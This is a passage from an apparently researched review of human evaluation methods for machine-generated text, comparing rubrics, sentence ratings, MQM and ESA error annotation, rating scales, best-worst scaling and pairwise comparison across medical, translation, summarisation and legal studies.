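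When Krishna and colleagues sampled only half the clauses, the summaries stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%. For biomedical summaries, using 30% of the clauses or fewer produced more disagreement than rating the whole summary. A team comparing two systems over hundreds of texts can accept the extra disagreement, but sampling is unsuitable for a clinic checking one answer, because a random three sentences out of six will miss a single dangerous sentence half the time.

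### Do ratings of whole texts reward length?

The two versions of the medical experiment ranked the sources differently. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| | GPT-4 | Llama | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answer | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correctness, sentences | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Relevance, whole answer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Relevance, sentences | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Risks, whole answer | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
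| Risks, sentences | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The physicians' answers ranked clearly last for correctness when whole answers were rated, but first, barely ahead of GPT-4's, when individual sentences were rated. Their answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length and elaboration for correctness, and that the sentence ratings were fairer.

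That explanation may be right, but there are others. A rater could reasonably mark down a short answer for leaving out something important even though every sentence in it is true, and the sentence ratings would not reflect that omission. The rule for combining sentence ratings also makes long answers more likely to fail, because any additional sentence could be wrong. If 1% of sentences are wrong, independently of each other, an answer with three rated sentences passes 97% of the time and one with six passes 94%. For risks, a physician's answer needed only one suitable sentence to pass, whereas the definition for whole answers requires all potential consequences. That lower standard could explain much of the rise from 0.03 to 0.29.

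*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), a study of news summaries, provides more direct evidence about length. The researchers divided human-written reference summaries into *atomic content units*, single facts with just enough context to make sense. For example, "Police arrested two men in Leeds on Monday" might become three units: that police arrested two men, that it happened in Leeds and that it happened on Monday. The researchers wrote about 11 units per reference summary for their main news collection, and crowd workers then checked which units appeared in each machine-written summary. A summary's score is the share of units found in it.

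The same pool of workers also rated summaries from 1 to 5 in three ways: without seeing the article, after seeing the article, and by similarity to the reference summary. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35, 0.22 and 0.27 for these ratings and about 0.75 for the units. The 0.27 and 0.75 are the most comparable, because both come from workers comparing a summary with a reference. Agreement on the summaries' total scores was almost exactly the same as the 0.75 for individual ticks, whereas the rubric's alpha in the therapy-note study applies only to individual ticks.

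Across 12 summarising systems, the average rating given after seeing the article correlated at 0.88 with average summary length. It correlated at 0.93 with the rating given without the article, which can't reflect how well a summary covers its source. The workers seem to have rewarded summaries they liked in general, even when asked about coverage.

However, counting facts rewards length too. The system with the longest summaries, GSum, included 44% of the units, while the one with the shortest, GLOBAL, included 36%. Liu and colleagues therefore reduced the scores of summaries longer than the reference:

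adjusted score = share of units found × e^min(0, (1 − length ÷ reference length) ÷ α)

They set the penalty's strength, α, so that scores no longer rose with length. This shrank the eight-point gap between the two systems to less than one point, so much of the apparent difference in content was due to length.

The choice of scheme could also reverse a result. In a smaller comparison of four systems, GPT-3 had the highest rating after workers saw the article (3.76) but included the smallest share of units (27%). BRIO, which was trained on this kind of summary, included 43%. Neither result proves which system was better, because the units measure similarity to one reference, and workers rated the references lower than the summaries from all four systems. High agreement on the units doesn't show that they were the right facts to include.

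### Errors in translations

Researchers in machine translation have tried more of these schemes than anyone else, because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares dozens of systems. At first, WMT annotators scored each translation's accuracy and fluency, and later ranked translations against each other. By 2017 the organisers had moved to *direct assessment*, in which an annotator gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. In 2022 they began adding descriptions of points on the scale.

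The main alternative is *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), which involves no overall judgement. A trained annotator highlights every error, assigns it to a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and marks it as major or minor. A formula then produces the score. One common version is:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed ESA, which combines the two. Annotators highlight errors as major or minor, without categories, and then score the translation from 0 to 100 with the highlights in view. The score doesn't have to follow from the number of errors, which avoids two problems with MQM's formula. Under MQM, a text twice as long with the same rate of errors gets a score twice as bad, and a single mistake that affects two words may count twice.

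The experiment compared rating schemes on 13 English-to-German translations of the same material, 12 by machines and one by a person. It collected new annotations under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and Error Span Annotation (ESA), and treated an earlier, more thorough round of MQM as the standard. Both new sets ranked 95% of the 78 possible pairs of translations in the same order as the standard. Existing direct assessment scores agreed with it clearly less often. Because the standard also used MQM, the comparison favours that scheme, which makes ESA's equal result more impressive.

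For single passages, the advantage of marking errors mostly disappeared. Rank correlations with the standard were all weak, at 0.21 for direct assessment, 0.19 for the new MQM annotations, and 0.23 and 0.25 for two rounds of ESA. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced the final ESA scores with scores calculated from the highlighted errors alone, the correlations dropped to 0.17 and 0.24, and the ranking of systems also got worse.

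In this case, counting errors also produced a ceiling effect, with more scores at the top of the scale than a single overall judgement gave. The new MQM annotators marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, so at least 47% of passages must have had none and shared the top score. In the earlier round, 31% of passages had no errors, whereas only 5% of the direct assessment scores were 100.

The number of errors marked depended heavily on the annotators. Those in the earlier MQM round marked 3.37 errors per passage in the same translations, about six times as many as in the new round. When MQM annotators repeated their work after two months, they highlighted an overlapping error in only 29% of cases, and in 12% when the severity and category also had to match. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports limited overlap between rounds of human annotation,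 at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and extra errors.

An overall score can make up for some missed errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and checked whether annotators noticed. With ESA, the damaged version got a lower score in 86% of cases but more highlighted errors in only 54%, so the score evidently reflected errors that annotators hadn't highlighted. With MQM, which calculates its score from the marked errors, the damaged version scored lower in 78% of cases. ESA was also quicker, with an average median time of 34 seconds per passage against 49 for MQM, and its annotators didn't need MQM training, which can double the hourly price.

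WMT soon adopted ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 evaluation used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people assessed, and MQM for the other two. Under the same scheme, correlations between annotators were as low as 0.17 for English to Maasai and as high as 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Neither the time annotators spent nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

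WMT (2026) lists contrastive ESA, a revised version of ESA, as the source of its human judgements for 2026. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes. The score now moves in steps of five points, with fuller descriptions of each range, and annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. The first change improved the instructions and the scale without making the unit smaller, so it is a useful check on the other experiments. In a test of this change with one translation on screen at a time, the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Better definitions can therefore produce some of the gain in agreement that researchers might credit to smaller units.

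In a separate, larger test, showing annotators three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the gap between annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. A translation's score fell by only about half a point when a stronger one was on the same screen, so the context effects described earlier were small in this test.

*In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 highlighted errors in 102,060 annotated items, an average of 5.5 per item, but does not sort the errors into categories. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a finer-grained scheme called RATE, which grades each error's severity on five levels, scores accuracy and fluency separately, and calculates the overall score from the errors.

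### Which qualities can be split

Factual correctness is the quality best suited to splitting, because a false statement is usually false wherever it appears. Annotators can compare a clause with its source or with medical knowledge and largely ignore the rest of the text. The evidence is strongest for faithfulness to a source, where annotators caught most of the planted errors, and this supports the sentence checks in the therapy-note study. Some errors still arise only when sentences are combined. For example, one sentence might give the right dose of a drug and another the right number of doses for a different strength of tablet. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that sentence ratings may miss such errors.

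Relevance is different because it depends on what the rest of the text has covered. One patient in the medical study asked whether the acne drug Accutane was like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she became pregnant. A sentence explaining that Accutane isn't an antibiotic answers half of her question. A rater has to consider the whole answer to judge whether that is enough, because another sentence may cover pregnancy.

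Dividing up a text doesn't reveal what it omits. An answer about Accutane could leave out the severe birth defects it can cause, and every remaining sentence could still be true and relevant. To find omissions, raters need a separate statement of what the text should contain, which can itself be divided into items. *UniSumEval* (2024), a set of human judgements of summaries, checks faithfulness sentence by sentence but completeness against a list of key facts. The 23 items for therapy notes and the atomic content units work the same way. In translation, the original text serves as the list, so ESA can provide a special tag for missing content. For medical answers, Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks, since physicians agreed poorly about risk information whichever unit they rated.

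Style is even harder to score this way, because no list of errors or missing facts fully describes it. In the 2025 translation evaluation, literary texts got the highest scores of any type. The organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, note that these texts, unlike most of the others, were not selected for difficulty. They also suspect that annotators asked to look for errors give high scores to error-free translations even if the author's voice has been lost.

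## Experiments that keep one overall judgement but change the response format

Likert ratings might cluster simply because five options are too few to record what an annotator noticed. If so, a team could skip the rubric and offer a longer scale, an unmarked line or a choice between texts. Researchers have tried all three while still asking for a single judgement per quality, though mostly with crowd workers or students rather than specialists.

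### Seven points or a line

Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared a scale of seven numbered and described points with an unmarked line labelled only at its ends. Raters moved a pointer along the line, and its position became a score from 0 to 100. Panels of 22 university staff rated weather forecasts, and panels of eight linguistics students rated descriptions meant to identify one image in a set. Computer programs had written most of the texts, and people had written the rest.

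The table gives agreement as Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters put the texts in the same order and 0 if there is no overall agreement among their orders. Where a cell has two values, the same panel rated everything twice. The last two columns show how many pairs of sources (programs or human writers) had significantly different averages.

| | Agreement, seven points | Agreement, line | Differences, seven points | Differences, line |
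|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, adequacy | 0.60 | 0.47, 0.60 | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Images, fluency | 0.64 | 0.68, 0.73 | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.49 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.53, 0.49 | 0.48 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |

The formats performed about equally. When the students repeated their line ratings for adequacy, W rose from 0.47 to 0.60, a change about as large as the biggest difference between formats. Ratings in both formats also predicted how often other people picked the right image from a description, with correlations of 0.91 for the seven-point scale and 0.87 and 0.93 for the line. Belz and Kow still recommend the line, partly because their raters strongly preferred it. They quote a 1941 complaint that defined points are a "constant source of vexation to the conscientious rater" whose opinion falls between two of them.

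Having to round to a whole mark does little damage to the scores, because the rounding error is small compared with the disagreement between raters. If opinions are spread over several marks, rounding adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, or 0.08. In the therapy-note study, the mean squared difference between two therapists' marks for completeness was 2.72, which implies an error variance of 1.36 for a single mark. Rounding would account for about 6% of that variance, and even an infinitely fine scale would remove only that part.

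This reasoning fails when there is a ceiling effect. If a therapist thinks that every note deserves between 4.6 and 5, rounding gives them all a 5 and erases the differences between them.

### Yes or no

Replacing a five-point scale with a yes-or-no question can lower agreement between annotators. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) presents a dataset of paired sentences, one from a scientific paper and one from a news story or tweet. In pilots, annotators either answered yes or no to whether the two sentences discussed the same finding, or rated how similar the information was from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for the yes-or-no question and 0.45 for the five-point scale, so the researchers chose the five-point scale.

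This result counts against the view that people always agree better on binary labels. On a scale, two people who see a borderline match may give it a 3 and a 4, which is a near miss. With a binary label, the same two people may say no and yes, which is complete disagreement. If their opinions follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r, splitting both at the middle produces answers with this correlation:

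correlation of yes-or-no answers = (2 ÷ π) × arcsin(r)

When r is 0.45, the result is 0.30, or about 0.26 if only a fifth of the pairs count as matches. Arithmetic could therefore explain more than half of the drop from 0.45 to 0.21, and the change in the question's wording may explain some of the rest.

However, two of the researchers reached an alpha of 0.73 with yes-or-no labels on 400 pairs. These pairs ranged evenly from unrelated sentences to near copies, so many were easy to label, and the two researchers knew exactly what they meant by a match. Yes-or-no labels work well when few cases are borderline. "The note mentions homework" probably has fewer borderline cases than "these sentences report the same finding", and far fewer than "this note is good".

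### Describing the points

Written descriptions of each point should help annotators divide up the scale in the same way, but annotators can still disagree considerably. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had 15 native Korean speakers rate answers from 31 language models to 90 requests about Korean culture and society. Five of the annotators were researchers and ten were hired for the task, and they received half an hour of training. For each request they had scoring guidance and a reference answer that represented a 5, and they had to justify every mark. Son and colleagues call the guidance a rubric, but annotators gave each answer they rated a single mark from 1 to 5, so this was a Likert rating with detailed instructions.

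Two annotators rated each answer. They gave the same mark 52.2% of the time, marks one point apart 30.7% of the time, and marks at least two points apart 17.1% of the time. Agreement was highest for answers marked 1 and declined towards 5, so the annotators recognised bad answers more consistently than excellent ones.

Random marks spread evenly over five points would match only 20% of the time. But no group rated the same answers without guidance, so it is unclear how much the guidance contributed. Some of the remaining disagreement probably arose because the guidance covered several things at once, including effectiveness, cultural accuracy and use of honorifics. Annotators still had to decide how much a wrong honorific should lower the score of an otherwise excellent answer.

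The translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues is better evidence that descriptions help, because it had a comparison group. But fuller descriptions and steps of five points reduced the difference between two annotators' scores by only about a sixth.

### Magnitude estimation

In *magnitude estimation*, annotators compare each text with a reference text that has a fixed score, such as 100. They give 200 to a text that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. Researchers usually analyse the logarithms of these scores, so that doubling and halving count as equal steps in opposite directions. Because the scale has no upper limit, annotators can always score a better text higher, which avoids the usual ceiling effect.

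Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) combined magnitude estimation with ranking in a method called RankME, in which annotators score the outputs of several systems relative to each other. They compared it with ordinary magnitude estimation and a six-point Likert scale. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 outputs from three systems that turn structured data into sentences. The workers judged naturalness, informativeness and overall quality, either all in one task or in three separate tasks. The table shows the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability.

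| | Likert | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, one task | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness, separate task | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality, one task | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quality, separate task | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, one task | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness, separate task | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME was the most reliable method for every criterion when workers judged each criterion in a separate task. But separating the tasks often had a larger effect than changing the format. Separate tasks raised the reliability of Likert ratings for quality from 0.02 to 0.41, while switching from Likert to RankME within the single task raised it only to 0.10. With separate tasks, the correlation between Likert ratings for naturalness and quality also fell from 0.54 to about zero, perhaps partly because workers judging naturalness no longer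 saw the source data.

The finer formats did not always separate the systems better. Only RankME distinguished all three systems on quality, and only ordinary magnitude estimation distinguished all three on informativeness. On naturalness, only the Likert ratings showed any significant difference. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports a much larger use of RankME, with 4,239 five-way comparisons for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. Both rankings divided the systems into five significantly different groups, but the second group contained 13 systems for naturalness and 11 for quality.

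In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested similar formats on replies to 50 Reddit conversations. Each format had its own group of 40 crowd workers. One group used a six-point Likert scale, and another ranked three replies from best to worst. The other two used magnitude estimation, with the reference reply's score either fixed at 100 or calculated by a program. The table gives both relative reliability, which is unaffected by differences in how harshly workers score, and absolute reliability.

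| | Likert | Reference fixed at 100 | Calculated reference | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, relative | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, absolute | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, relative | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, absolute | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between the two qualities | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Magnitude estimation with a fixed reference was the most reliable, although workers took about 43 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the Likert scale. However, under magnitude estimation, replies with high readability scores also tended to have high coherence scores (last row), so the second score added little to the first. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference score acted as an anchor for both judgements. If workers settle on a number near the reference for both, the scores can be very consistent without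 being a good measure of coherence in particular.

These reliabilities are also probably higher than a small expert panel could expect. They seem to describe the average rating of a whole group, since they are mostly lower for smaller subgroups. If so, a single worker's rating of readability had a relative reliability of about 0.07 on the Likert scale and 0.32 with the fixed reference. Group size also weakens another of the study's conclusions, that people with no experience of such evaluations rate more reliably. The inexperienced subgroup was larger in every format (33 people to 7 in one case), so its averages would be more reliable anyway.

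### Best-worst scaling

In *best-worst scaling*, annotators see a few items at a time, typically four, and pick the best and the worst instead of giving each item a mark. If they pick A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, they have ranked every pair except B and C, which is five of the six. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which annotators picked it as best minus the share in which they picked it as worst, so scores range from −1 to 1. An item that appears 80 times and is picked as best 40 times and as worst 8 times scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

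Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers score 3,207 English words and short phrases for how positive or negative they were. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, each term appeared in eight different sets of four, and ten workers picked the most positive and most negative terms in each set, so both methods used the same number of annotations. The researchers then randomly split each method's annotations in half, scored the terms from each half and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. This *split-half reliability* was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95.

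The gap was much wider for phrases that were harder to judge:

| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Nine-point ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation, such as "not" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Individual workers were also sometimes inconsistent. They rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, and changed their answer in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points.

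However, best-worst scaling took more work for the same number of annotations. Each term appeared 80 times under best-worst scaling and 20 times under rating, and every best-worst annotation involved two choices. The extra reading hardly matters for phrases as short as "nothing wrong", but it would for the 150 therapy notes. The usual minimum of 1.5 sets per note would require 225 sets of four. If one therapist judged each set, the panel would have to read 900 notes, counting repeats, three times as many as it did for two ratings of each note.

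Evidence on longer texts is mixed. Santhanam and Shaikh found no clear gain from ranking chatbot replies. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared five-point ratings with best-worst scaling on two collections of news summaries. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the split-half reliability of scores for whole systems was 0.88 for best-worst scaling and 0.46 for ratings. On the other collection, XSum, it was 0.90 for best-worst scaling and 0.93 for ratings.

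A ceiling effect probably explains the difference. *SummEval*, where the experts' consistency ratings clustered at 5, also used CNN and Daily Mail articles. A worker who would give four summaries a 5 must still choose the best and the worst, so has to look for small differences. XSum summaries tend to contain more factual errors, which can show up in five-point ratings. For individual summaries, Krippendorff's alpha was low (at most 0.25) with both formats and in both collections, so the better figures apply only to comparisons between systems.

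Forced choices can also spread out the scores of texts that don't differ in quality. Suppose all the notes in a batch are equally good, each appears in eight sets of four, and a therapist picks the best and the worst at random. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1, a range-adjusted spread of 0.13. The completeness totals for the models' therapy notes had a spread of only 0.08. The average best-worst score is also always zero, because every set has one best and one worst text, so a batch of dangerous notes gets the same average as a batch of excellent ones. Choices between two texts, which the next section compares with rubrics, have the same limitation.

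### Turning written reasons into scores

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, kept a coarse rating but added a written explanation, from which a language model worked out a finer score. Their dataset contains about 12,600 judgements of answers to questions about news articles, written by language models and two human experts. The method has four steps:

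1. Five crowd workers judge how complete an answer is. Each chooses "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", lists the sentences from the article that the answer should have covered, and explains the choice in writing.
2. After reading a collection of the explanations, the researchers write a rubric of deductions. Missing minor details cost 5 to 30 points out of 100. Missing a major part costs at least 40, or more than 50 if the answer gives less than half of the correct information.
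3. GPT-4 receives the article, one worker's label, explanation and list of missing sentences, and the rubric. It converts the worker's judgement into a score from 0 to 100, without seeing the answer itself.
4. The labels "complete" and "missing all" skip this conversion and become 100 and 0, because their explanations rarely contain any nuance.

The last step greatly limits what the method can add. Workers chose "complete" 67% of the time, "missing minor" 11%, "missing major" 4% and "missing all" 18%, and the 85% of judgements labelled "complete" or "missing all" get no finer score. Two random judgements have about a 49% chance of sharing a label before the conversion and at least a 48% chance of sharing a score after it.

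To check the converted scores, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 judgements, 105 of which had one of the two middle labels. The table compares four methods by their average distance from the experts' mean score.

| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
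| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

The rubric was essential, because without it GPT-4 did worse than the fixed values. But most of the improvement didn't depend on the individual explanations. In the bottom row, every "missing minor" gets 78.6 points and every "missing major" gets 50.9, which are GPT-4's averages for those labels, and this worked almost as well as scoring each explanation. This mapping has only four values, like the original scale.

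The explanations helped rank the "missing minor" answers, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between GPT-4's scores and the experts'. The correlation was only 0.20 for "missing major" answers, but the experts also hardly agreed with each other on those. Counting the sentences that a worker had listed as missing ranked the answers at least as well, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.35. The count predicted the actual scores poorly, but these correlations suggest that much of the finer information was in the list of omissions, which is close to what a rubric would record.

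The sample's many middle labels also make the gain look larger than it would be in practice. With the labels in their original proportions, the average error would be about 1.4 points for GPT-4 with the rubric and 2.2 for the fixed values. The experts were also scoring the workers' opinions, so a low error means that GPT-4 interpreted an opinion as they did, even if the worker was wrong about the answer.

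Agreement between workers barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after it. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as a success because they wanted finer scores that preserved real differences of opinion, but the conversion had little room to change agreement, since it left 85% of the judgements unchanged. The conversion also can't fully reconcile two workers who notice the same omission and label it differently. In one example, several workers noted that an answer about sherpas left out the risk that they might not return, but disagreed about whether the omission was minor or major. The rubric gives an answer at least 70 for a minor omission and at most 60 for a major one, so these workers' scores would remain at least ten points apart.

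### What one finer score leaves out

A more precise score still doesn't show what the annotator objected to. Novikova and colleagues also asked workers to tick one box if a sentence left out information from the source data, and another if it added information that wasn't there. TGen was the best system at avoiding omissions and Slug2Slug the best at avoiding additions, but the two tied on RankME scores for informativeness. More precise scores might have separated them, but only by giving more weight to one kind of error. Workers had no instructions about which kind was worse.

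Written explanations can reveal the kind of error only if the annotator mentions it. If a therapist rates the smoker's note 3 for completeness and writes that it lacks a direct quotation, a model could turn that comment into 62 points, but nobody would know whether the therapist had overlooked the missing questionnaire result or had noticed it and thought it unimportant. With a rubric, the therapist has to say whether the result is missing and how much that matters. A clinic that wants to correct the note needs these separate criteria, but a team that only needs to know which of two systems people prefer does not. For that team, best-worst scaling may work better than a five-point scale when most texts are good.

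## Tests against known differences in quality

Testing whether scores separate good texts from bad ones requires an independent measure of quality. For legal work, one team had a language model write better and worse answers to the same request. Medical educators have compared checklists with experts' overall ratings since at least the 1990s, using doctors at different stages of training.

### Legal answers at three levels

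In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10) judged Claude Opus 4.6's answers to 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for prospective jurors. The model answered each task under three versions of one prompt. In each version, it was told to show the same level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, decisiveness and nuance, which was either excellent, good or intermediate. The model wrote 50 answers at each level, so two lawyers working on the same task usually read different ones.

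For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level. The lawyer alternated between scoring the answers with a rubric on one task and using *comparative judgement* on the next, which meant comparing the answers in pairs and picking the better one each time, with no ties allowed. Experts at the legal software company Harvey had written a rubric for each task. Each rubric has 2 to 26 criteria, with points for substance, structure and style and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

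The study compared rubrics with direct choices but collected no Likert ratings, so it cannot show whether rating each answer from 1 to 5 would have worked better or worse than either method.

| | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" | 18 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
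| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 16 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Yang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation by pooling all the lawyers' judgements on each task, ranking the three levels from them, and comparing that ranking with the intended order. With three levels and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Random orders average zero, so the rubrics' 0.150 is not far from what guessing would produce.

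The gap is much smaller in the second row because pooling judgements magnifies a modest advantage. About 17 lawyers made each comparison for each task. If each of them had a 67% chance of choosing the intended answer, the majority would be right 93% of the time. At 54%, the majority would be right 64% of the time. The first row is more relevant to ranking systems with a large panel, and the second to a law firm that asks one partner which of two drafts is better. In the second row, comparative judgement is ahead by 13 percentage points but still wrong a third of the time.

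### Widely spread scores that barely separated the levels

As a share of the points available, the rubric scores covered the whole range at every level, without clustering or a general ceiling effect. From that chart alone, a researcher might have concluded that the rubrics discriminated well.

Yang and colleagues then paired every answer at one quality level with every answer at another and compared their points on each criterion where an answer could earn points. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

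Ties explain only part of the failure. If 85% of answers met a criterion whatever their level, two answers would tie on it about 75% of the time, but a rubric can still distinguish better texts from worse ones if the untied comparisons mostly favour the better text. Here, the "excellent" answer won only 57% of the untied comparisons with "intermediate" ones, and the better answer won an even smaller share between neighbouring levels.

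Most of the spread must have come from something other than the intended levels. Some tasks were probably harder than others and some lawyers stricter, and the 50 answers at each level were not all alike. The lawyers agreed to some extent about which answers deserved points, with a reliability of 0.442 for the answers that more than one of them scored. Part of that agreement may reflect differences in task difficulty.

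The deductions do not explain this result either. When Yang and colleagues removed them, the rubrics ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" in 63% of tasks instead of 57%, and "excellent" above "good" just as often as before.

A more likely explanation is that the criteria mostly covered completeness, which varied little between answers. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, predominantly completeness. The same model wrote all the answers from the same source passages, so an "intermediate" answer may well have included most of the required points. If so, the lawyers were right to tick them, and the rubric correctly recorded that the answers had similar content. Other criteria might have captured any differences in depth and nuance, and Yang and colleagues accept that a different set of rubrics could have done better.

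The standard may also be unreliable, because the levels are those the prompt requested and the text the model produced may not match them. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and found this one realistic. The model GPT-5.4 also compared neighbouring levels and preferred the higher one in 69 and 67 of 100 pairs. But that check used comparative judgement, the method that later did well, and GPT-5.4 may have responded to the same surface features as the lawyers.

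### How much of the advantage was length?

The most obvious surface feature was length. "Excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones, and the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer only 66.9% of the time, so they were clearly not always picking the longer one, but length could still have influenced them.

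To test this, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by the original difference in word count. If the "excellent" answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 such comparisons, all between versions of pairs they had judged before. They preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

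A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that doesn't, Q. It assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

The drop from 70.3% to 43.7% is 26.6 points, and L is half of that, or 13.3 points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so Q is 7.0 points and length accounts for 13.3 ÷ 20.3, or about 66%, of the advantage. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 94%.

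This result does not show that two thirds of the preference was bias, because the rewritten answers may have been better as well as longer. A longer legal answer may deal with more exceptions, and a model told to write 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis. The size of the gap in length also made little difference in the original comparisons, where lawyers chose the higher level 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest.

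If the model is right, lawyers would choose the "excellent" answer 57% of the time when lengths were balanced. That is close to the rubrics' 54%, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because rubric totals may have benefited from length too, and the reversal experiment covered only the comparisons.

The time saving should be treated with similar caution. Half of the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more, and 600 words alone take roughly two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, so lawyers must often have skimmed or relied on having read an answer in the previous comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts such as favouring longer answers may explain part of the speed.

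### When the longer answer is worse

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, used almost the opposite kind of text. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference, and looked for pairs that would mislead a careless judge. Reasons for keeping a pair included a complicated request, faulty reasoning behind a plausible conclusion, or a rejected answer that was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone.

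Annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions for each request, without seeing the answers. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and removed subjective or unnecessary questions.

Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs with the human-written rubrics and with rubrics from the language model Gemini. They chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%. The gap is too large to be due to chance with 100 pairs, but two annotators are a very small panel.

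One request in the collection shows how a rubric can favour the worse answer. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric checks whether the answer identifies the missing rate and requests it. The machine-written rubric checks the calculation, so even careful scoring with it favours an answer that uses an invented rate of 3% over one that requests the real figure.

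The 92% accuracy is limited evidence about rubrics in general, because the annotators used the rubric to help them choose between two answers rather than scoring each answer alone and comparing totals. They also didn't judge the pairs without a rubric, so the machine-written rubrics may have barely improved their accuracy or even lowered it. Chen and colleagues warn that a machine-written rubric below a certain quality is worse than no rubric, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that with people.

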